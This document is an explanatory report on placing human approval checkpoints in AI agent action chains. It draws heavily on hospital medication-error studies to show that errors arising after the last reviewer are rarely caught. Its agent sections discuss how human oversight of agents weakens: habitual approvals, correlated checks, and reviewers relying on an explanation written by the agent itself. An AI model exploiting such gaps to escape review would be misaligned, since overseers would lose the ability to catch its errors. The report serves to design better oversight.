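# Where human approval checkpoints must sit in agentic AI action chains

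## Action chains, approval checkpoints and what it takes to catch an error

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs a person. A single action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, is a tool call. The ordered series of actions that finishes a task is an action chain. Later actions build on earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can affect many of them before anyone sees it.

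An approval checkpoint is a point where the chain stops until a person approves or rejects what comes next. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, divides this stop into four parts: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes as the reviewer directs. Each stop takes time and attention, and long chains contain many actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Plenty of existing automation has no checkpoint. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that in workflows on the automation platform n8n, a person stood between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78% of cases. In 68.32%,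 the output led to the action directly or through program logic alone.

### A short chain, and which of its steps anyone can undo

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database by finding people who appear twice, merging their records, and emailing each customer to confirm the details now on file. The company keeps its records in HubSpot, a commercial customer database, and sends mail through Gmail.

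| Step | Tool call | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for contacts with similar names or addresses | Nothing to undo; the call only reads |
| 2 | Save a list of pairs to merge | Yes, by editing the list |
| 3 | Merge each pair | No |
| 4 | Draft an email to each merged customer | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| 5 | Send the emails | For 5 to 30 seconds |

Although the merge looks routine, users cannot unmerge the two records afterwards (HubSpot help page, *Merge records*). They can partly reconstruct the second contact by removing its email address from the merged contact and creating a new contact with it. HubSpot's page for programmers, *Merge contacts*, gives the same warning beside the tool call. In step 5, the sender has five seconds by default to recall the message, according to Levine (2023), *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the sender can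 only write again.

If the agent mistakenly pairs a father and son who have the same name and address at step 2, the error is at first one line in a list, which takes a few seconds to delete. After step 3 the two men share a record, and after step 5 one of them may have read the other's details.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. The second condition is needed because most bad actions have some remedy. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, uses a similar definition. It treats an action as reversible if an exact inverse exists, compensable if some follow-up leaves the world in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes a mistaken notification as compensable, since a cancellation message can follow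 it, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. An email at step 5 could be either, because a wrong greeting is easy to correct but the disclosure of another customer's address is not.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a stricter test for full restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, the user must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The merge fails because HubSpot offers no way to write the two old records back. The emails fail the last condition, and a backup cannot fix that. Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. They put 62.1% in the class that covers read-only calls and 21.5% in the least reversible class, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. These draft labels are unreliable. When Sufi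 re-rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the first set, and 67 of the others came out as less reversible than before. A company that wants to stop its agent before irreversible actions therefore cannot simply look up which actions those are.

Actions also become less reversible over time. In the same authors' file tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. Undoing a noon edit that evening may therefore erase someone's afternoon of work.

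### Where a person can come in

People often speak of a "human in the loop" as if it were one thing, but a person can take several positions along a chain, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, points out that each gives a different view of the work. For the customer task they are these:

- Approval of the plan, before the agent does anything. The person reads "find duplicates, merge them, email the customers" and can object to merging at all. The father and son are not in the plan, because the agent has not found them yet. The review makes the general point: someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments, the particular values that the agent later passes to a tool.
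- Approval of each action. Every merge now comes up with its two names, but so does every search and every draft. An operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, the review notes, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune repeated prompts out.
- Approval before selected actions. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The selection can also depend on circumstances. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe agents that run alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.
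- Confirmation at intervals, say after every fifty merges. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much independence to design into an agent, mentions systems that gather feedback at regular intervals. A fixed interval takes no account of what the agent is about to do, and forty-nine merges may already have gone through.
- Interruption during the run. The agent does not ask; the person watches and steps in. At the far end of the essay's scale the user is only an observer, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch. Interruption saves the father and son only if somebody notices the pair before the merge runs.
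- Review afterwards. The person has the finished database to look at and as much time as the job deserves. The merges have already happened.

In practice people mix these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the output. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), people who drop step-by-step supervision still have to do the work of checking, but it moves to before, during and after the run. The paper proposes concentrating human attention where uncertainty is high, before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and wherever an action affects people other than the one who set the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only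 after taking an irreversible action.

### Preventing, detecting, intercepting, repairing

Hospitals faced this problem long before software agents existed, and they have better vocabulary for it. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues developed common definitions for the World Health Organization in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), after finding that researchers used the same words for different things. Their running example is a unit of blood connected to the wrong patient's line. If a nurse notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss. If the blood flows but happens to be compatible, the error has reached the patient without causing harm. If the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident.

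Prevention stops an error from being made. For example, a rule that lets the agent merge only contacts with identical email addresses would stop it from listing the father and son as a pair. Detection is discovering an error at any time. Interception is catching an error after it is made but before it does harm. It requires detection and enough time and authority to stop what follows. Repair reduces harm after it occurs, and examples include HubSpot's new contact built from the leftover email address and treatment for the transfusion reaction.

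The most troublesome confusion is between detecting an error and intercepting it. A manager who spots a wrong merge in the activity log the next morning has detected the error. But people can detect most errors through logs and final reviews and still intercept none of them if the irreversible step came first.

### The arithmetic of successive checks

Give each check a detection rate, d, the share of the errors reaching it that it catches. A check with a rate of 0.8 lets through 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. For an error made at step k, number the checks that come after that step and before the harm from 1 to n. The chance that the error does harm is then

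(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ).

If no check remains, the product has no factors and equals 1: the error always gets through. (The formula counts every uncaught error as harmful. In life some do no damage, by luck, so it gives an upper limit.)

Suppose the customer task has two checks. A colleague reads the list of pairs after step 2 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, then a supervisor approves each merge just before it runs and catches 50% of those that remain. Of 100 wrong pairs on the list, 20 get past the colleague and 10 get past the supervisor. If the list is right but the agent later enters the wrong contact number in the merge call, the colleague has already finished and only the supervisor can catch the error, so 50 of 100 such errors get through. If the error arises after the supervisor has clicked "approve", all 100 get through. These results differ only because of where the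 error arises, since both people are equally careful in each case. A third reviewer who reads the emails before step 5 might well notice a wrong merge, but would not reduce the number that get through, because the merge is already permanent.

Hospital safety specialists use the same calculation. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, calculates that if a process has errors in 10% of cases and a second person catches 95% of them, errors remain in 0.5% of cases. The 95% is the best result among the studies it cites, and several of the others found much lower rates.

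The multiplication assumes that the checks fail independently, so that the second check catches the same share of the errors the first one missed as it does of errors in general. This is often false. If the colleague has already removed every error the supervisor can spot, the supervisor catches none of the rest, and 20 wrong pairs get through instead of 10. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) notes that "Correlated failures don't multiply," so two nurses who each miss one error in twenty can't be assumed to miss only one in four hundred together.

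ISMP traces the correlation to causes of error that both people share. A second person is unlikely to repeat the first person's slip, such as a miscalculated dose, but a badly designed label can mislead both. Telling the second person what to expect has a similar effect, so ISMP wants the two to work without knowing each other's results. When people review an agent's actions, the shared source of error is often a summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that the system that acted may also write the explanation and validation of its action, and two reviewers who both read that text are not two independent checks.

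A detection rate also depends on the kind of error. Lean Blog retells an anonymous nurse's account, which it could not verify, of drawing insulin and the diuretic Lasix into each other's syringes. A colleague checked the patient, the insulin label, the order, the blood sugar and the dose, found them correct, and signed. The insulin then went into a vein from the Lasix syringe. No rule required anyone to check that syringe, so the colleague's detection rate for this error was zero, however careful she was.

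### Four stages between a prescription and a patient

Giving a drug in hospital is an action chain carried out by people. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), divides it into four stages. In ordering, a clinician chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. In transcription, if the hospital works on paper, a clerk or other intermediary reads and copies the order. In dispensing, a pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with other drugs, then releases the right quantity in the right form. In administration, a nurse usually gives the drug to the patient.

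The primer's example is heparin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on body weight. If a doctor orders too much and the pharmacist notices, PSNet still counts the order as a medication error. If the patient receives the overdose and bleeds, the bleeding is an adverse drug event, an injury from the use of a drug. An error that could have injured the patient but did not, either because someone caught it or by luck, is a potential adverse drug event.

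The hospital medication process is a useful comparison for AI agents for three reasons. First, it is a chain: the pharmacist works from the doctor's order, and the nurse works from what the pharmacist sends. Second, its last step is hard to undo, because staff can treat an overdose but cannot remove an injected drug. Third, researchers have counted its errors at each stage, which hardly anyone has done for agents. AHRQ's *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs* draws on two studies from 1995 and attributes 39–49% of medication errors to ordering, 11–12% to transcription, 11–14% to dispensing and 26–38% to administration.

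Those shares show where errors begin. The proportion caught is a separate measure, and it varies between stages far more than staff skill would explain. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* (Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen, 2021) reports that administration errors are the least likely to be intercepted before they affect the patient. The formula would predict this, since almost no steps follow administration.

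## The Harvard study of where medication errors are caught

In 1993 a team led by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health spent six months looking for drug errors in two Boston teaching hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General. They mainly wanted to learn why errors happen, but they also recorded which ones somebody caught in time. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) gives the results by stage. Staff caught 48% of the dangerous errors that arose when doctors ordered drugs, and 2% of those that arose when nurses gave them.

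The study covered all adult patients, except those in obstetrics, on 11 intensive care units and general medical and surgical wards between February and July 1993. They received roughly 700,000 doses, with about five dangerous errors in every 10,000.

### How the team found and counted errors

Trained nurses visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about incidents and read every patient's record. If something looked like an error, the people who knew about it spoke to an interviewer from their own profession. The researchers promised confidentiality and kept the answers out of disciplinary proceedings. Two physicians independently classified each incident. Every two weeks, a group at each hospital, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and a systems analyst, met to decide where in the chain each error arose and why.

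The team kept only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. That left 264 events, of which 70 were preventable adverse drug events and 194 were potential ones.

The groups counted 334 errors in those 264 events, because they found errors at more than one stage in 55 of them. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the groups recorded errors at ordering, dispensing and administration, since the pharmacist and the nurse had each had an opportunity to stop the drug. This rule counts a failure to catch an earlier error as a new error, which could distort any comparison between stages.

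### The share caught at each stage

| Stage where the error arose | Errors | Caught in time | Not caught, no injury | Not caught, patient injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 (20%) | 41 (32%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 (63%) | 2 (5%) |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 (55%) | 4 (11%) |
| Administration | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 (67%) | 40 (32%) |
| All | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 (47%) | 87 (26%) |

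Ordering and administration produced almost the same number of errors and injuries, but staff stopped 63 of the ordering errors and only two of the administration errors. Most of the administration errors they missed did no damage, by luck. Missed ordering errors injured the patient more often, in 41 of 67 cases, compared with 40 of 124 at administration. Part of the reason may be that a wrong order can repeat with every dose until somebody changes it.

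Nurses made 86% of all the catches and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 ordering errors that staff stopped, nurses stopped 55 and pharmacists eight.

The table's rows show where errors arose, so they don't make a case for reviewing work early. Nurses, who work near the end of the chain, caught 55 of the 130 ordering errors, while pharmacists caught 8, or 6%. If the other 122 all reached the nurses, the nurses caught 45% of them. That rate is approximate, because nurses also checked orders after a clerk had copied them and may have caught some errors before a pharmacist looked. Part of the difference is probably that the pharmacy sometimes lacked the test results and clinical details that would have shown an order to be wrong, while the nurse could see the patient.

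The study didn't test moving a review to a different point in the chain, so its figures can't show whether early or late review catches more errors. They do show that almost nobody catches errors that arise after the last reviewer has finished.

Intercepting an error also takes authority, which the Boston staff did not always have. A nurse or pharmacist who doubted an order sometimes could not work out which doctor had written it, or could not reach that doctor. Others raised their doubts and were rebuffed. The hospitals had some procedures for such disputes, but many nurses and pharmacists did not know about them or thought them unworkable. Leape and colleagues attributed four errors to this problem alone.

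### The same kind of error at both ends

The stages produce different kinds of error, so ordering errors may simply be easier to notice. The paper's data on wrong doses, the most common type of error (95 of 334), allow a partial test of this. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that arose at ordering (70%) and 2 of the 34 that arose at administration (6%).

Staff caught only two administration errors of any type, so both must have been wrong doses. They caught none of the other 92 administration errors, but 28 of the 80 ordering errors that were not wrong doses, or 35%. That rate was lower than for wrong doses at the ordering stage, but far higher than for wrong doses at the bedside.

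Prescribing and administration errors are harder to compare than they seem, because a "wrong dose" means something different in each case. Several people will read a doctor's order that says grams instead of milligrams, but when a nurse sets an infusion pump too fast, the drug is already flowing.

The causes differ in a similar way. Ordering errors most often happened because the doctor lacked knowledge of the drug (36% of errors) or information about the patient (24%). One doctor, for example, ordered potassium without knowing that the patient's kidneys had failed. A colleague who has the missing knowledge can spot such a mistake by reading the order.

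At administration, lack of drug knowledge was still the most common cause, but it accounted for only 15% of errors. Slips and memory lapses, failed checks of the drug's identity or dose, and trouble with infusion pumps and drips caused 57 of the 126 errors, or 45%. Twelve patients received the wrong drug after a failed identity check, and two received ten times the ordered dose after a failed dose check.

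Leape and colleagues noted that most nurses worked alone most of the time, which sometimes kept them from asking for help. Nurses also prepared about 40% of intravenous drugs on the units. In some cases, one person calculated the dose, drew it up, mixed it, labelled it and gave it without a pharmacist involved.

The number of people who handle an order after an error and how obvious the error is therefore both contribute to the gap between 48% and 2%. The study was not designed to separate these factors. However, slips and memory lapses caused 73% of transcription errors, and staff still caught a third of all transcription errors, so the next person to handle an order can evidently catch some inattentive mistakes.

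### Allergy checks that failed together

The allergy checks at one of the Boston hospitals show how far real checks can fall short of independence.

On paper the protection was thorough. As many as six people could record an allergy, in various parts of the medical record, and hospital rules called for an allergy check at every stage. In practice it went like this:

- The admitting doctor noted allergies in the patient's history, but a doctor who took over later had no single reliable place to look.
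- Whoever stamped a new order sheet was supposed to copy the allergies to the top of every page, and rarely did. Sometimes the allergy was there and a doctor ordered the same drug on the line below.
- Pharmacists were supposed to look for allergies on their computer screens before dispensing, but the pharmacy knew only about allergies that appeared in the orders.
- Nurses were supposed to compare each drug with the allergies on the patient's medication record before giving it.

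In 15 cases, doctors ordered a drug to which the patient had a known allergy, and about a third of such orders got past every later check. Three independent checks that each caught half the errors reaching them would let through only one in eight.

The nurses stopped ten orders of this kind and gave the drug to five allergic patients. These add up to 15, and if they are the same 15 orders, the checks at transcription and in the pharmacy caught none of them.

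A single omission could disable several of these checks at once, because most of the hospital's apparent defences relied on the same handwritten note. If nobody copied the allergy onto the order sheet, the pharmacist could not find it there. Leape and colleagues describe how a covering doctor who has never seen the patient can then telephone an order to a new nurse, and the patient gets the drug.

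One of the two hospitals was already replacing this arrangement with a single computer record of allergies and an automatic warning when the doctor places an order.

### Whether the counting creates the result

The most obvious reason to distrust the 2% is the rule that counts one overdose at several stages. A doctor's uncaught mistake can be counted again as an administration error. Because these repeats are uncaught by definition, they add to the number of administration errors without adding any catches, which lowers the rate.

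At most 334 − 264 = 70 of the errors can be repeats, because there were 334 errors in 264 events and each event had at least one. Even if all 70 occurred at administration, removing them would leave 126 − 70 = 56 errors there, of which staff caught two. The share caught would rise from 1.6% to 3.6%, still less than a tenth of the share caught at ordering.

The team's companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen, Laird and colleagues, 1995), allows a closer estimate. It analyses the same six months, covering 4,031 admissions, and reports that staff intercepted 48% of errors at ordering and 0% at administration. AHRQ PSNet credits the paper with providing the rationale for computerized ordering and bar-coded administration.

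AHRQ's range of 26–38% for the share of errors made during administration, at the bedside, reflects the difference between the two papers. Leape and colleagues give 38%, and Bates gives 26%. Bates's full breakdown appears in MDedge's *Digital Prescribing Reduces Errors on Many Levels*, a news report of a talk: 49% at ordering, 11% at transcription, 14% at dispensing and 26% at administration.

If those percentages describe the same 264 events, with each event placed at one stage, they can be turned back into numbers and set beside the 334 errors:

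| Stage | Errors, Leape and colleagues | Events, from Bates's percentages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | about 129 | 1 |
| Transcription | 40 | about 29 | 11 |
| Dispensing | 38 | about 37 | 1 |
| Administration | 126 | about 69 | 57 |

The two papers match almost exactly on ordering and dispensing, so nearly all the repeats seem to be at the other two stages, with about 57 of the 70 at administration. Without those 57, the rate at administration would be 2 of 69, or 3%. This estimate relies on rounded percentages, and the two papers may not have sorted every event in the same way. But it is within the 3.6% limit, and no plausible correction would bring the rate at administration close to the rate at ordering.

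The difference between 2% and 0% probably has the same cause. AHRQ's *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors*, a summary of both papers, reports that staff intercepted 83 of the 194 potential adverse drug events. Leape and colleagues count 91 intercepted errors, so eight of those were additional entries for events already counted. The two catches at administration may well be among them. For instance, a nurse might prepare an overdose as ordered and then realise that it was too much. That is one intercepted event, which began at ordering, but it could count as two intercepted errors, one of them at administration.

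### Errors that nobody recorded

The study could count only what its investigators found, and some intercepted errors leave no record. Leape and colleagues give the example of a doctor who telephones a wrong order and changes it when the nurse questions it, so only the corrected order is written down. For this reason, they thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher.

The same must happen at the bedside, as when a nurse picks up the wrong vial, reads the label and puts it back. To bring the administration rate up to 48%, nurses would have had to correct between 49 and 115 dangerous errors this way during the study, depending on how many of the 126 recorded errors were repeats. Over six months, that is roughly one or two a month on each of the 11 units, which is entirely possible.

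The 2% covers only bedside errors that got past the person who made them, and it is hard to see who else would have caught those. It leaves out slips the nurse corrected before finishing the step, so the share of all bedside slips corrected in time would be higher. Counting the unseen corrections doctors make while ordering would raise the rate for that stage too.

Missing records can also hide failures. If a nurse gives the wrong drug and signs for the right one, the chart looks normal unless the patient reacts. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) warns that error rates depend dramatically on how researchers look for errors. In one study it cites, Jha and colleagues found 617 adverse drug events by three methods. Chart review picked up 65% of them, computer surveillance 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Direct observation finds the most errors, and observers in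 a study by Barker and colleagues recorded mistakes in 11% of doses, excluding doses given at the wrong time. The Boston team read charts and questioned staff but did not watch nurses give drugs. Any dangerous errors they missed as a result had reached patients, so including them would further lower the share of administration errors that were caught.

The study's age affects the ordering figure more than the bedside one. Doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand and entered only about 12% by computer. Software that rejects impossible doses now stops some ordering errors before anyone else sees them, and electronic orders don't need a clerk to copy them. Both change the number and kind of errors that reach the pharmacist and nurse, so the ordering figure is unlikely to be exactly 48% today. But a nurse giving an injection alone has nobody after them to catch a mistake, whether the order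 came on paper or on a screen.

The hospitals were also large academic centres in one city. Leape and colleagues expected error rates to differ elsewhere but thought the underlying problems would be familiar to most hospitals.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since reported, from very different hospitals, how often errors are caught at each stage. Administration errors remain hard to catch, but the share of ordering errors caught varies greatly.

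The closest match to the Boston study is *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists* (2007), which covered 678 admissions and 16,938 medication orders in the children's units of a large American community hospital. Specialist pharmacists reviewed the orders and then followed how staff used the drugs. Under this system, staff intercepted 78% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors but none of the potentially harmful administration errors, which accounted for half of the preventable adverse drug events.

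The Boston pharmacists had stopped only 8 of 130 ordering errors, so it seems review early in the chain can work well when the reviewers specialise in the patients concerned. The hospitals and patients differed, so the improvement can't be credited to the pharmacists alone. However good their review of the orders was, it could not catch mistakes that nurses made later.

A Swedish study, *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020), found a smaller gap in 775 incident reports, mostly filed by nurses. Among incidents whose outcome could be judged, the error did not reach the patient in 177 of 301 prescribing incidents (58.8%) and 47 of 330 administration incidents (14.2%).

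The 14.2% doesn't really measure catches, though it looks high beside Boston's 2%. The paper's examples of errors that did not reach the patient include an antibiotic infusion that nobody had signed for and a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who had no current prescription for it. The missing signature is a paperwork error, and the missing prescription means there was no drug to intercept. Staff also report only a fraction of incidents, and they report near misses less often than serious errors.

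Reports can even reverse the pattern. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* examined reported Swedish errors with injected cancer drugs, 25 of which began when doctors prescribed or transcribed an order and 25 in the pharmacy. Every one of the doctors' errors reached the patient, while nurses stopped some of the pharmacy's, even though the doctors' errors had more checks ahead of them. But a pharmacist who phones a doctor about a strange dose and gets it changed may regard that as ordinary work and never file a report, so the reports could include the prescribing errors that got through and hardly any of those that were caught.

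Low interception rates across a whole ward are harder to interpret because they depend on the mix of errors. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* found that staff in Japan intercepted 23 of 186 potential adverse drug events (12%), compared with 43% in Boston. The largest group of medication errors in the Japanese study, 39%, concerned monitoring patients already taking the drug, and little comes after that stage. *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward* (Gebremariam, Sema and colleagues, 2023) found that 97.75% of 491 errors in an Ethiopian emergency ward reached the patient. The most common error was an omitted dose, which nobody later in the chain would handle.

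The most serious exception comes from a different Ethiopian hospital, and incident reporting can't explain it away. Dedefo, Mitike and Angamo (2016), in *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events*, followed 233 children on one ward for about a month. They reviewed charts daily, joined ward rounds and interviewed families. They also recorded where staff caught each error:

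| Where the error arose | Errors | Caught at transcription | Caught at dispensing | Caught at administration | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 235 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 215 |
| Transcription | 12 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dispensing | 21 | – | – | 15 | 6 |

Staff caught only 8.5% of ordering errors, although every later step in the chain was a chance to catch them. They caught 66.7% of transcription errors and 71.4% of dispensing errors, where fewer checks remained. The paper lists none of the 179 administration errors as caught.

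Dedefo and colleagues counted every medication error, whereas Leape and colleagues in Boston counted only dangerous ones, and staff may not bother to stop an order that looks harmless. The numbers for transcription and dispensing are also small. Still, at administration, staff stopped 15 of 21 dispensing errors and none of the 215 ordering errors that got that far.

They were plausibly comparing what the pharmacy sent with what the doctor had ordered. That comparison exposes a wrong bottle, but not a wrong order that was copied and filled correctly, because then the bottle and the order agree. To catch a wrong order, a person has to know what it should have been, and lack of knowledge about the drugs was the most common cause of error on this ward. But in Boston, nurses caught 55 of the 130 dangerous ordering errors, so people late in the chain can question the order.

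## A second nurse at the bedside: what double-checking achieves

In Boston, staff caught only 2% of the errors that arose when nurses gave drugs. To catch such errors, many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the engineering idea of building in a backup. Double-checking spread worldwide before anyone had tested on a ward whether it reduced errors.

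In one of the most detailed tests of double-checking, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. Where the hospital required a double-check, errors were about as common in doses that got one as in doses that did not.

### Independent and primed checks

The Sydney hospital required an independent check for most drugs. Under its policy, the second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the prepared drug, among other things, and neither nurse was to share details of the drug beforehand.

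Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy training followed the nurses between 7 am and 10 pm over 22 weeks in 2016. They recorded each drug, dose and route without seeing the child's chart, and put each check into one of four classes:

- Independent: the two nurses separately completed every step that the observer could see, such as comparing the drug with the chart and the amount in the syringe with the order.
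- Primed: on at least one step, one nurse gave the other the detail to be checked. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"
- Incomplete: the nurses skipped at least one step.
- None: the nurse gave the drug without a second check.

A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' records with the charts. Apart from timing, any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. This definition is far broader than the Boston team's, which covered only dangerous errors.

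| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked | 3,332 (94%) | 416 (26%) |
| Independent checks among these | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of an error with a double-check by the odds without one, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a lower ratio means errors were less likely with the check. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted the ratio for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances.

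The rules required a second nurse to check some doses independently, but 92.5% of those doses got a primed check and only 1.0% got an independent one. The study therefore tested primed checks, and its results don't establish whether independent checks work.

The result for mandatory checks is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. Only 231 of those doses went without a complete double-check, so the comparison group is small, and the interval includes a modest benefit but not a large one. If the error rates are read as the share of doses with an error, an odds ratio of 0.65 would reduce that share from 71% to about 61%. The second nurse would then catch roughly one error in seven, far fewer than the 95% in ISMP's calculation.

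Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding her. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year.

### Why the optional checks did better

Independence cannot explain the better result for optional checks, since only seven of the 416 were independent. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a real doubt. A nurse who is unsure of a dose can tell her colleague what worries her, and both will look at it carefully. Two findings fit this explanation. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and there were 17.3 dose errors per 100 doses with an optional check, compared with 29.0 without. If nurses did pick out the doubtful cases, those doses probably started with more errors than the rest, and the odds ratio understates how much the checks helped.

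But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the study cannot establish whether the second nurse prevented mistakes. Careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer mistakes on their own. The statistical adjustment covers years of experience, but nobody recorded how careful each nurse was. Nurses were also more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and an undistracted nurse might have got the dose right alone.

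Despite the difference in the table, mandatory and optional checks could also have had the same modest effect, since their confidence intervals overlap from 0.65 to 0.95.

### Two signatures, one judgement

The Sydney nurses were not unusual. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in the north of England. Most medicines there required an independent second check, but very few got one. One nurse said colleagues would show her a bottle, name the drug and the amount they wanted, and wait for a yes or no.

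Each dose needed two nurses' signatures, and a primed check was the quickest way to get them. Sutherland and colleagues call the process "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff for anything more, and some saw no point in it when they knew both the child and the drug. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a fair argument about the prescription, but someone could still have made a mistake when drawing up the dose.

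Inconsistencies in the rules made them less credible. At one hospital, one nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler, but two were needed if it had a spacer, the plastic chamber that makes an inhaler easier for a child to use. When a medication safety officer asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines, the service refused at once.

The second nurse in these cases steps in at the right point, while the drug is still in the syringe and she has the authority to stop it. But she judges whether her colleague's account sounds plausible instead of working out what the order requires and checking that the syringe contains it. Software users who approve an agent's actions by habit also sign off without an independent check.

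A double-check can miss an error even when it covers the step where the error occurred. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 ordering or preparation errors when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error.

Hospitals have tried to get nurses to double-check more often. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what changes that. Recurring reasons include interruptions, workload and the lack of a free colleague. Junior nurses also hesitate to ask senior ones, for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

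The review includes four attempts to improve double-checking, and they mostly show how easily a hospital can measure the wrong thing. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses small stickers for the second signature on insulin records, and documented checks rose from 35% to 72% of doses. But a signature doesn't show whether the second nurse worked out the dose. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, researchers secretly watched nurses before and after a programme of lectures, posters and written procedures. Second checks of dose calculations fell from 79.3% to 4.7%, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one.

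### What the earlier trials can show

Few earlier studies were good enough to show whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checks or how often nurses did them. They rated three as good quality, and one of those reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

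Another of the three studies observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that errors were much less likely with a double-check (odds ratio 0.44). As in Sydney, the checks were not randomly assigned.

The third was a simulation in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a patient after researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. The wrong dose was noticed by 33% of pairs who double-checked and 9% of those who single-checked. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. However, the double-check group was giving insulin and the other group was giving midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not a double-check is required. The trial was also so small that the odds ratio for noticing the wrong dose could be anywhere from 0.90 to 27.74. ISMP lists this trial as evidence for double-checks, while Koyama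 and colleagues count it as showing no significant association. Both readings are defensible because the measured effect was large but very uncertain.

Two randomised trials on real wards had other problems. In the first, on wards for elderly patients, nurses gave 129,234 doses and made 2.12 errors per 1,000 with double-checks, compared with 2.98 without. But errors fell on every ward during the trial, and the researchers counted them partly from voluntary reports. In the second, which covered 5,238 insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the charts for errors in the other group. That method favours double-checks, but the trial still found no significant benefit after adjusting for differences between individual nurses.

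Only three of the 13 studies recorded whether and how checks were independent or primed. Most of this literature therefore measures the effect of having a second nurse present, not the effect of a second judgement.

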